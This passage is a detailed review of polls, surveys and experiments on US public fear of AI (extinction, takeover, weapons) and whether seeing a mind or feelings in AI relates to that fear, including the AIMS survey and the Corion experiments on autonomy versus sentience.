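When pollsters mention weapons, they ask about weapons that people make or deploy. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 44% of respondents were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned about AI leading to "the creation of harmful weapons". When asked whom they trusted more to make decisions about deadly force, 53% chose military leaders and 3% chose the military's AI systems. Another 16% said "both equally", which may include people who trust neither, since the poll didn't offer that option.

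Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), the poll behind the ITIF report, questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI. It found 54% were very concerned about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement". Only 21% supported developing and deploying such weapons, and 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

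The 54% may mostly reflect a general distrust of AI, because people were about as worried about online tracking as about machines that choose whom to kill. Morning Consult asked about six scenarios, including misinformation, mass surveillance and other countries' military AI, and between 53% and 56% of respondents were very concerned about each one.

Neither poll asked about AI seizing weapons that humans had kept from it, so neither measures fear of a takeover.

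### How wording changes fear for human survival

Pollsters have asked about extinction in more ways than any other outcome. Besides the polls above, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to name up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction.

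| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |
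| *The Argument*, in Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

Timing may explain some of this spread, since the two highest figures come from a month when warnings about AI were widely reported. But the October poll came later and found only 33%, so wording must account for much of it. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could *potentially* threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably be concerned about that, but would have to say no if asked whether extinction is likely.

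YouGov's list of causes is the hardest test of worry about AI, because AI was listed alongside nuclear war (chosen by 55%), climate change (34%) and pandemics (26%), and someone very worried about AI could still leave it out. The option was also worded "Robots / artificial intelligence", which may have made some people think of science fiction.

The word "AI" may itself increase concern a little. In another poll from March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, compared with 45% for AI. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should be concerned about "a technology" as about AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also arise because people find a named threat easier to picture.

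Many of these fears don't seem to be political priorities. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two issues. They may not fully believe their own answer, or they may feel that there is nothing they can do. The truck driver in the Los Angeles Times article said he had no way to control what happens with AI.

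### Whether people think feelings make AI more dangerous

Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that AI systems with subjective experience are more dangerous to humanity than those without. This was one of 14 statements, of which each respondent saw a random seven. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Most respondents who had a view therefore linked subjective experience to danger, although the standard argument for AI takeover doesn't depend on AI having subjective experience.

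Another part of the survey suggests a reason. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No ability on the list drew that answer from a majority of researchers. If people think that advanced abilities require feelings, they will naturally expect an AI with feelings to be more capable, and a more capable AI could do more damage. The survey didn't ask people to explain their answers, so they may equally have been imagining an AI that felt resentment or wanted to live.

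People can also agree with the statement without thinking that AI feels or ever will, just as someone can say a tiger would be more dangerous than a dog without believing there is a tiger nearby.

The public shows little support for the legal rights that worry Bengio and Elmoznino. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 14% said conscious AI systems should have some legal rights or protections, and 55% said they should not have any. Wording matters here too, since Dreksler and colleagues found that more people agreed than disagreed that the law should protect AI systems with subjective experience. Their respondents were much less supportive of giving such systems autonomy or civil and political rights.

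### How far the two beliefs could overlap

Even when polls measure the two beliefs separately, their totals limit how many people can hold both. In the Fox poll, 52% of voters were concerned about AI taking control, and in the survey by Anthis and colleagues, about 20% of respondents thought some AI was already sentient. If both figures held for the same 100 people, at most 20 could hold both beliefs, so between 32 and 52 would be concerned about AI taking control without believing that any AI is already sentient.

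In general, the share who fear without believing is at least the share who fear minus the share who believe. The calculation gives a much lower minimum if belief includes expecting AI to become conscious in the future:

| Fear | Belief | Minimum who fear without believing |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take control (Fox News, 52%) | Some AI is already sentient (Anthis and colleagues, 20%) | 32% |
| AI will take control (Fox News, 52%) | AI is or will be conscious (YouGov 2026, 40%) | 12% |
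| AI will end the human race (YouGov 2026, 45%) | Some AI is already conscious (YouGov 2026, 7%) | 38% |
| AI will end the human race (YouGov 2026, 45%) | AI is or will be conscious (YouGov 2026, 40%) | 5% |

The top two rows combine different samples. Fox polled registered voters in 2026, while Anthis and colleagues surveyed US adults in 2023, and the minimum of 32% would be too high if belief in sentient AI had grown since 2023. In the bottom two rows, the same people answered both questions, but these rows measure fear of extinction rather than takeover. Sampling error could account for the last minimum, since each of the poll's figures has a margin of error of 3.8 points.

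"Without believing" includes everyone who answered "not sure". If we count only people who fear extinction and deny that AI will ever be conscious, the minimum falls to zero. Only 33% of YouGov's respondents denied it, so the 45% who feared extinction could all come from the other 67%.

The table shows that most people who fear AI do not think it is already conscious. It doesn't show whether people who believe AI is or will be conscious are more afraid than others, because the YouGov totals would be the same if all of these believers were afraid or if none were. If fear and belief were unrelated, 40% of the fearful would be believers, the same share as in the rest of the public. Then 18% of the public would both fear AI and believe it is or will be conscious, and 27% would fear it without believing this.

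YouGov's breakdowns by age, race, education and other traits give mixed hints about whether belief in AI consciousness goes with fear of AI. People without a college degree were more likely than graduates to say that AI is already conscious (9% against 4%) and to be very concerned about it ending the human race (20% against 14%). Hispanic respondents were also more likely than white respondents to give each of these answers. Black respondents were the least likely of the three groups to say that AI is already conscious (4%), but nearly as likely as Hispanic respondents to be very concerned (25% against 27%). The poll included only about 150 Black and 150 Hispanic respondents, and a pattern between groups may not hold for individuals.

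## The AIMS survey: whether the same people hold both beliefs

Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research organisation, has run the AIMS survey since 2021, asking each respondent how much of a mind they see in AI and how threatening they find it. The two views are only weakly related. Contrary to the science-fiction story, people who see more of a mind in AI tend to find it slightly less threatening.

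### The waves and their questions

AIMS respondents come from the online panels of Ipsos and several other survey firms. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) weighted the first wave to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and later waves followed the same approach. Each wave has its own sample, so AIMS can track changes in US opinion but not in any one person's views.

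| Wave | Dates | US adults | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | Moral and social attitudes to sentient AI |
| Main, 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | The same |
| Supplement, 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | Risk, safety and language models |
| Main, 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | The same as 2021 |

The institute ran another main wave and another supplement in 2025. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions both without giving results. Between the first two main waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and newspapers covered a Google engineer's belief that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

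The share of people who believe sentient AI already exists hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) reports that 16% of respondents in 2021 and 18% in the main 2023 wave held this belief. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives a figure of 17% for 2024. Fewer people thought ChatGPT in particular was sentient. In the 2023 supplement, 10% said it was, 37% weren't sure and 53% said it wasn't, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a short summary of the results.

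The supplement is the most useful wave for studying fear because it included questions about extinction and human control as well as general harm. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 4 means no opinion. The average was 5.07 for the statement that AI "may be harmful to future generations of people", 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 4.39 for harm to the respondent personally. For "AI is likely to cause human extinction" it was 3.86, slightly toward disagreement.

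None of the questions describes a takeover. The two closest are whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems and whether today's language models seek power.

### Two clusters of attitudes

Sentience Institute averaged related answers in the supplement into indices and correlated the indices with each other. The indices formed two clusters, one about risk and one about morality.

Three indices made up the risk cluster. "AI Risk" combined the extinction item with doubt about human control and the view that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. "Perceived Threat" combined the three harm items. "AI Caution" combined support for global bans on developing sentience in AI, on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids. People who scored high on one index tended to score high on the others.

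In the morality cluster, the mind people attributed to language models, concern for how humans treat AI, positive emotions such as awe and compassion, and trust in AI also went together. Correlations between the clusters were negative, so people who saw more mind in language models tended to be less threatened and less cautious. People with the beliefs in the risk cluster also tended to oppose a "bill of rights" for sentient AI. They may worry that rights would make a dangerous AI harder to switch off, or they may dislike AI in general.

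The caution index is the hardest of these to interpret. Two of its three bans concern altered humans, and a person could support the third, a ban on sentient AI, out of concern that such an AI would suffer.

To see how strong the link between mind and threat is, it helps to turn to the main waves. In *World-Making*, Pauketat and colleagues pooled the 2021 and 2023 data, which gave them 2,401 people. Their measure of perceived mind averaged four ratings of current AI: experiencing emotions, having feelings, thinking analytically and being rational. These are some of the correlations:

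| | Perceived threat | Support for the three bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Tendency to anthropomorphise machines | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Belief that artificial beings have spirits | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Perceived threat | | 0.47 |

A correlation of −0.15 is small by the usual standards in psychology, although Sentience Institute cites research suggesting that preregistered studies typically find correlations of about 0.16. If both sets of answers followed a bell curve, about 45% of people in the top half for perceived mind would also be in the top half for perceived threat, compared with about 55% of people in the bottom half for perceived mind. Many people therefore see a lot of mind in AI and also fear it.

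For the 2026 YouGov poll, the same calculation implies that 18% of the public would hold both views if fear of extinction and belief in present or future AI consciousness were unrelated, and about 16% would if the correlation were −0.15. This is only a rough guide because the questions differ from those in AIMS, but it shows that a correlation of this size changes the overlap very little.

Perceived mind correlates much more strongly with moral consideration. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and rated how necessary it would be to campaign for AI rights. Their ratings correlated at 0.51 with perceived mind and at −0.18 with perceived threat.

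The link between fear and moral consideration is less settled. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis found that caution was not correlated with moral consideration of sentient AI in the 2021 wave, but the two were negatively correlated in the 2023 supplement. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also did. The supplement put much more emphasis on risk and dropped the word "sentient" from several items about how people should treat AI. Someone might agree that humans should respect a sentient robot but see no reason to respect a robot vacuum cleaner.

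### What goes into a mind score

In the supplement, people rated how far the language models of 2023 had each of 14 capacities. The researchers then grouped the capacities with a factor analysis. Where the 2007 study had found two dimensions, experience and agency, three groups fitted these answers best:

| Factor | Capacities, with their loadings |
|---|---|
| Cognitive-relational | maintaining human-safe goals (0.87), being rational (0.85), being friendly with humans (0.85), thinking analytically (0.79), upholding human values (0.73), understanding human values (0.72), situational awareness (0.66), controlling themselves (0.50), self-awareness (0.39) |
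| Self-direction | seeking power (0.86), having their own motivations (0.85), deciding their own goals (0.74) |
| Affective-experiential | having feelings (0.67), experiencing emotions (0.64) |

A loading shows how closely an item tracks a factor. Self-awareness loads almost as strongly on self-direction (0.38) as on the factor it is listed under in the table. The two feeling items load at only about 0.25 on self-direction, and "seeking power" loads at 0.02 on the factor for feelings.

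The researchers also tried models with one and two factors. They measured misfit with RMSEA, a statistic for which 0.08 or lower counts as good. RMSEA was 0.174 for one factor, 0.117 for two and 0.060 for three.

People appear to distinguish an AI that has its own goals from an AI that has feelings. In the terms of the 2007 study, agency has split into autonomy and a separate part made up of competence and good behaviour. Respondents who thought that language models decide their own goals also tended to think that they seek power. This is close to the standard argument for takeover, which predicts that an AI would seek power in pursuit of many different goals. Belief that the models have feelings was largely separate from these beliefs.

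This makes the overall mind score in the supplement awkward to use. It gives the 14 ratings equal weight, and only two of them are about feelings. Several others are close to the opposite of a threat rating. Someone who gives language models 90 out of 100 for "maintaining human-safe goals" is unlikely to call them harmful, so part of the negative correlation between mind and threat follows from the choice of items. The "seeking power" rating has the opposite effect, but fewer items work in that direction.

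An overall score can even hide a relation that runs in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perceived threat correlates at −0.3 with the nine cognitive-relational ratings taken together, at +0.3 with the three self-direction ratings and at +0.3 with the two feeling ratings. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the three groups are uncorrelated with each other and equally spread out. The correlation between threat and the overall score is then

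(9 × −0.3 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3) ÷ √(9² + 3² + 2²) = −1.2 ÷ 9.7 ≈ −0.12

In this example, people who think AI has feelings are more afraid, and so are people who think it has its own goals. But a researcher who looked only at the overall score would conclude that people who see more mind in AI are slightly less afraid.

The four-item score from the main waves is less prone to this problem. None of its items are about safety or friendliness, and two are about feelings. The four ratings are also fairly closely correlated, at about 0.5 on average, which leaves less room for the feeling items and the thinking items to affect the result in opposite directions.

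Anthropomorphism also correlates slightly negatively with threat. The measure covers whether the average robot has consciousness, whether the average computer has a mind of its own, whether AI has intentions and whether a digital simulation has emotions. People who believe in AI feelings therefore seem unlikely to be much more afraid than everyone else. The data are public, so anyone could check this directly by correlating threat with the two feeling items alone.

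A positive link with fear seems most plausible for self-direction. Sentience Institute suggests that future research look at how such capacities relate to specific fears about AI autonomy.

### Trust and support for regulation

Trust could explain the negative correlation without any direct link between perceiving mind in AI and fearing it. In the supplement, people who attributed more mind to language models also trusted AI more. Bullock and colleagues found that trust in AI correlated at −0.43 with perceived risk, which they measured with the three harm items and the extinction item. If perceived mind correlated with trust at 0.35, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.35 × −0.43, or −0.15, between perceived mind and perceived risk.

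Exposure to AI explains little of the negative correlation between perceived mind and perceived threat in the pooled main waves. It is a possible explanation because heavy users of chatbots may both trust them and see a mind in them. But exposure, which includes both using AI devices and following stories or news about AI, correlates at 0.40 with perceived mind and at only −0.08 with perceived threat. Among people with equal exposure, the correlation between mind and threat would still be about −0.13.

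Bullock and colleagues mainly studied what predicts support for regulation, specifically for slowing AI development and for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Age, gender, politics and other background facts, including exposure to AI, explained only 6–8% of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised that to 20–28%, and then adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

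Perceived risk was the strongest predictor in the final model. Among people alike on all the other predictors, a person one standard deviation higher on perceived risk was 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down and 0.59 higher on support for bans. Trust in AI was associated with less support for both, and trust in government with more. The model did not include perceived mind, so we can't tell from it whether seeing a mind in AI affects support for regulation.

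Simple correlations can mislead, as the result for trust in government shows. On its own, this trust was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI down (−0.05), but the relation became clearly positive (0.23) once the researchers controlled for trust in companies and in AI. This happened because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and those who trust the companies tend to want less regulation. Similarly, the correlation between mind and threat might disappear or even become positive among people who trust AI equally.

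### Science fiction fans

Films such as *The Terminator* combine the two beliefs in one plot, so science fiction fans might hold both. The supplement included the statements "I am a sci-fi fan" and "Reality matches science fiction".

Compared with other people, science fiction fans tended to trust AI more, feel more positive about it, care more about how humans treat it and support a bill of rights for sentient AI. People who thought that reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk, but that belief was more strongly linked to trust and positive emotions.

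Some of these people may have been thinking of helpful machines, which are also common in science fiction. People who already like technology may also watch more science fiction. The 2021 wave's results are consistent with the supplement's. Greater exposure to stories and information about AI predicted more moral consideration on five of six indices, while owning a robot or AI device didn't predict it on any.

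### How both averages could rise

Average perceived mind and average perceived threat both rose between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports 93 comparisons between the two main waves. Only nine, including these increases, were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

It is tempting to conclude that Americans became more afraid because they saw more mind in AI. But averages can rise together even when the people who score high on one measure score low on the other. Here are four invented people, with mind ratings from 0 to 100 and threat ratings from 1 to 7:

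| | Mind, 2021 | Mind, 2023 | Threat, 2021 | Threat, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 60 | 80 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 70 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **45** | **55** | **3.5** | **4.5** |

Both averages rise, but nobody's ratings rise on both measures. Ana and Ben, who see little mind in AI, feel more threatened by it than before. Carla and Dev see more mind in it but feel no more threatened. In both years, the person who sees the most mind in AI feels the least threatened.

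The real changes could have happened this way, or everyone could have moved up a little on both. AIMS didn't survey the same people twice, so its data can't show which happened.

The rise in perceived mind was also mostly a rise in perceived thinking ability. Perceptions of AI as "thinking analytically" increased in particular, which is unsurprising a few months after ChatGPT's release, while the share of people who said sentient AI already existed stayed about the same. Growing belief in AI feelings is therefore a poor explanation for the growth in fear.

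By 2024 the averages may no longer have been rising together. Average threat was 4.72, up from 4.52 for the two earlier main waves combined, while average perceived mind was 45.6, slightly below the earlier 46.2. These differences are small, and Pauketat and colleagues urge caution about trends in the survey, but the differences don't suggest that perceived mind and threat have to rise or fall together.

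The detailed correlations describe opinion only up to mid-2023, when GPT-4 was new. Even in late 2024, only 29% of the national sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI. Far more people have now talked to an AI, and to much more capable ones, so the relation between perceived mind and perceived threat may have changed.

### How much the sample matters

In 2024 the institute also gave the survey to 1,510 US adults from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Many studies of how people see AI minds use Prolific because it is quick. The institute chose the site's "Representative Sample" option, which matches participants to the population on a few characteristics, including age, sex and ethnicity.

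The answers differed significantly from those of the national sample on 82% of the items. These are some of the differences:

| | National sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Say sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Average perceived mind (0–100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Average perceived threat (1–7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

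The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample, but Pauketat and colleagues could not explain the gap with characteristics like these. People with more exposure to AI usually see more mind in it, so the Prolific participants should have given higher mind ratings than the national sample, but they gave lower ones. Researchers therefore can't reliably correct a Prolific sample by adjusting for how much its members use AI.

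Perceived mind and perceived threat were negatively correlated across individuals in the earlier waves. Comparing the two samples' averages would instead suggest a positive correlation, because Prolific participants scored lower on both measures.

The national sample is also limited because it comes from people who signed up to take surveys. Their attitudes to technology may differ from the general public's even if their education and income match the census. A Prolific sample is less of a problem for experiments than for polls because random assignment spreads its peculiarities evenly across the groups, though an effect might be larger or smaller in the general public.

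### What could be causing the correlation

Sentience Institute suggests that the influence could run in either direction. Fear might make people less willing to see a mind in AI. Someone uneasy about chatbots, for example, might reassure themselves that "it's only a program". Or seeing a mind in AI might make it less frightening, because something that seems to understand you is easier to get along with. A general liking for technology could also make people both more willing to see a mind in AI and less afraid of it, in which case changing one attitude would not affect the other.

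The direction of causation matters for anyone who campaigns about AI. The institute worries that continued attention to AI risk may reduce people's moral consideration for AI. It would have that effect if fear makes people care less about AI, but not if both attitudes come from how much someone likes technology. Between 2021 and 2023, perceived threat rose and support for protecting sentient AI fell, but the fall was not statistically significant.

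The institute called for experiments to settle such questions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports one set of experiments, in which describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did.

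## Experiments that describe a machine as feeling or as acting on its own

People who read that an AI acts on its own tend to rate AI in general as slightly more harmful. Reading that an AI has feelings can make people uneasy and makes them care more about how humans treat AI, but it doesn't reliably make them rate AI as more harmful. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of the same machine.

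### Why a machine that feels is unnerving

The earliest of these experiments grew out of research on robots. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, up to a point where the resemblance becomes unnerving. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012), who had both worked on the 2007 study of mind perception, proposed that mind perception causes the dip. They argued that a humanlike face makes a robot seem able to feel, which people don't expect of machines.

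The first experiment used Kaspar, a lifelike robot built at the University of Hertfordshire. The researchers recruited 120 people at subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a 12-second film of either Kaspar's face or only the wiring at its back. Everyone then rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Ratings averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, so even the face wasn't very unsettling. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar was more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

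A face changes many things besides perceived feelings, so the next experiment used a machine without one. Forty-five people read about an imaginary "Delta-Cray supercomputer". In one version it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. In another it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions". In a third it could "independently execute actions" and had self-control and the capacity to plan ahead. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5:

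| Description of the computer | Unease | Perceived experience | Perceived agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal but more powerful | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| Feels | 3.27 | 4.53 | 1.83 |
| Plans and acts on its own | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.97 |

The computer described as feeling was much more unnerving than the other two. Cohen's d between it and the normal computer is about 4.4, which is very large, partly because ratings for the normal computer were bunched near the bottom of the scale.

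The result for agency is less certain. Only about 15 people read each description, so the experiment would usually have missed even a medium-sized effect. A computer that plans and acts on its own may still be somewhat unnerving too.

Gray and Wegner then tested the reverse case, a human who lacks feeling. They showed 44 people a picture of a man and described him as normal, as unable to plan or make goals, or as unable to feel "pain, pleasure or fear". The man who couldn't feel was the most unnerving, at 2.88, compared with 1.98 for the man who couldn't plan and 1.88 for the normal man. So people seem to be reacting to a mismatch with their expectation that humans feel and computers don't.

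If so, the unease might fade as people get used to machines that talk about feelings. Gray and Wegner thought familiarity was one reason the planning computer bothered people so little, since some machines could already do a good deal on their own.

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar order in online experiments about a new generation of robots. Participants found robots that could feel eerier than robots that could plan and control themselves, and found those eerier than robots that were mere tools. Agency made a difference here, unlike in the supercomputer experiment, which may have been too small to detect its effect.

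By contrast, *Now you feel it, now you don't* (2016) reported that people found humanoid robots and humans eerier the less they saw them as having a typical human mind, although the link was less consistent for robots. The best predictor of how eerie people found robots was how useless the robots seemed. That study relied on people's own impressions of the robots' minds, whereas the vignettes gave people a mind to imagine, so the two methods may not measure the same reaction.

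### Unease and fear of harm

Feeling creeped out by something is different from expecting it to cause harm. A ventriloquist's dummy can unnerve someone who knows it will never hurt them, and a badly wired kettle is dangerous without being creepy. Someone could likewise be unnerved by a computer that feels hunger and still see no way for it to harm anyone.

The experiment with the man partly supports this distinction. If people found feelings themselves threatening, a man without any should have reassured them, but he made them uneasy. He might have reminded them of a psychopath, though, in which case some of that unease was fear.

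Experiments on threat are more informative about autonomy than experiments on unease. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow commands. People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as more threatening, felt more negative about them and were more opposed to robotics research.

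Złotowski and colleagues measured realistic threats (to jobs, resources and safety) and identity threats (to what makes humans distinctive). The autonomous robots increased both. Both also statistically accounted for part of the opposition to research, and realistic threats often accounted for more of it than identity threats did.

However, the experiment described the robots as both autonomous and able to ignore commands, and autonomy often doesn't involve disobedience. A gardener who decides which bed to weed first has autonomy, but may still stop when their employer asks. A robot that can ignore commands is much closer to one that humans can't control, so the experiment may overstate how threatening autonomy is by itself.

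Feelings may also add to fear when they come with intelligence. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kitchens and Meier (2025) found an AI with both thought and emotion to be scarier than one with only one of them. But thought isn't the same as autonomy, since a chess program can work out its moves without choosing which game to play.

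### An imaginary assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments that varied autonomy and experience. They call experience "sentience" and define it as the capacity to sense and feel.

They first ran three pilot studies with 374 people to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. People defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. Another group ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. They associated sentience mainly with pain, pleasure and moods, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. They also associated free will with autonomy, so the two ideas overlapped in people's minds before anyone had read a vignette.

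In the main experiments, 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a new "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Readers got a list of seven facts and a short story about a cool breeze:

| | Corion has it | Corion lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | It "can turn themselves on at any time". When the breeze comes, it switches itself on and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. | It "cannot turn themselves on ever". It stays off until it is needed for another calculation. |
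| **Sentience** | It "has unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods. It feels "intense pleasure" at the breeze and stays contented for a long time. | It "does not have moods or emotions". It feels nothing and goes on being unable to perceive the world. |

The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy, and the second, with 256, varied only sentience. The third, with 741 people, varied both in all four combinations, so some people read about a Corion that was autonomous but felt nothing, and others about one that felt but couldn't act on its own. The fourth, with 1,451 people, repeated the third without the words "autonomy" and "sentience" in the descriptions. It began with 1,530 recruits, but 66 failed an attention check and a technical error removed 13 more.

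After the description, everyone read the same story about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and told it to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Since all the groups read this story, it can't by itself explain the differences between them. It may still have contributed to those differences, because overtime is a worse injustice to an assistant that can feel miserable about it.

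People then rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind on scales from 0 to 100. The three questions about harm came from AIMS and were about robots and AIs in general. A description of Corion could therefore affect the harm ratings only if readers applied what they had learned about one imaginary assistant to AI as a whole.

### What happened to perceived harm

The descriptions changed how autonomous or sentient Corion seemed. In the first experiment, the Corion described as autonomous scored 75 out of 100 for autonomy, and the other version scored 12. In the second, the Corion described as able to feel scored 69 for sentience, and the other version scored 6.

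The effects on perceived harm were far smaller. This table gives them as Cohen's d. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate, since they are worked out from the published test statistics:

| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | 0.28 | not varied |
| Second | 256 | not varied | 0.32 |
| Third | 741 | 0.24 | 0.02, not significant |
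| Fourth | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06, not significant |

Describing the machine as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied autonomy. In the first, the difference was about half a point on the 7-point scale. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the autonomous version would give a higher harm rating than a random reader of the other version about 58 times in 100. For the fourth experiment, the same calculation gives about 53 times in 100. The difference in that experiment only just reached significance (p = .043, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if autonomy had no effect).

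Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm in the second experiment but had no detectable effect in the third or fourth. The fourth was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than 0.17, so any increase was below what psychologists usually call a small effect.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increases perceived threat more than sentience does. The consistency of the autonomy result supports this conclusion, and the third experiment provides the best evidence for it. The fourth experiment doesn't show it on its own. Only one of its two effects was significant, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.06 could easily be chance. The average effect across all the experiments, weighted by their size, is about 0.16 for autonomy and at most 0.08 for sentience. The sentience figure is a maximum because the test statistics don't give the direction of the tiny effects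 in the last two experiments.

These results look different from the AIMS correlations, in which people who saw more mind in AI felt slightly less threatened, but both can be true. Someone who likes technology may see more mind in AI and fear it less than their neighbour does, and still become a little more worried after reading about an assistant that switches itself on.

The experiments also offer little support for the idea that thought and emotion are especially frightening together. Every version of Corion could think, at least well enough to solve problems and summarise information. If the finding by Kitchens and Meier applied here, adding feelings should have made Corion scarier in every experiment, but it did so only in the second.

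Adding feelings to autonomy also made little difference. In the third experiment, people who read about a Corion with both rated AI as more harmful than those who read about one with neither or with feelings only. But neither effect strengthened the other, and in the fourth experiment no two of the four groups differed significantly. Kitchens and Meier studied fear and perceived existential threat, so the difference in measures may explain some of the disagreement.

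### Support for bans

People also said whether they supported the three bans from AIMS (on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids). Reading that Corion was autonomous made no significant difference to their support in any experiment. That isn't very surprising, because none of the bans would stop anyone from building an autonomous AI.

Describing AI as sentient raised support for the bans in the second experiment (d = 0.30), lowered it in the third (about −0.15) and didn't change it in the fourth. The ban on sentient AI doesn't explain this pattern, since Pauketat and colleagues got similar results when they left it out.

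A simple explanation for the conflicting results is that the true effect is close to zero and the two smaller experiments missed it in opposite directions by chance. The fourth experiment was larger than the other three combined, so its null result is the best single estimate. A more complicated explanation is that reading about a feeling machine might lead people to support a ban on such machines out of fear or oppose one out of sympathy, and that the balance could shift with the news.

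### Whether feelings suggest autonomy

Reading about a machine's feelings made people more afraid in the second experiment but not in the third or fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers who learn only that a machine feels also assume that it acts on its own, and that this assumed autonomy is what worries them. Readers could assume that Corion was autonomous in the second experiment because its description didn't specify whether it was, while the descriptions in the third and fourth did.

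The ratings of Corion fit this explanation well. In the second experiment, people who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher (d = 1.64) than people who read that it didn't, although the two descriptions differed only in their information about sensing and feeling. In the last two experiments, where readers had separate information about autonomy, the equivalent effect shrank to about d = 0.4 but didn't disappear. Some people still thought that a Corion with feelings must have a little more autonomy than that information suggested.

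Participants also inferred sentience from autonomy, but less strongly. Reading that Corion was autonomous raised its sentience rating by about 30 points in the first experiment. When participants were given both facts, autonomy had an effect of about 0.25 on perceived sentience, while sentience had an effect of 0.4 on perceived autonomy.

A rough calculation can check whether assumed autonomy is enough to explain the fear. In the first experiment, a rise of 63 points in perceived autonomy came with a rise of 0.48 in perceived harm. If harm rises in proportion, the 37 points of assumed autonomy in the second experiment should have raised it by about 0.28. The actual rise was about 0.52, nearly twice as much, though the margin of error (0.12 to 0.93) includes 0.28. The third experiment detected no effect of sentience on perceived harm. The same calculation gives an expected rise of only about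 0.03 standard deviations, which would be too small to detect.

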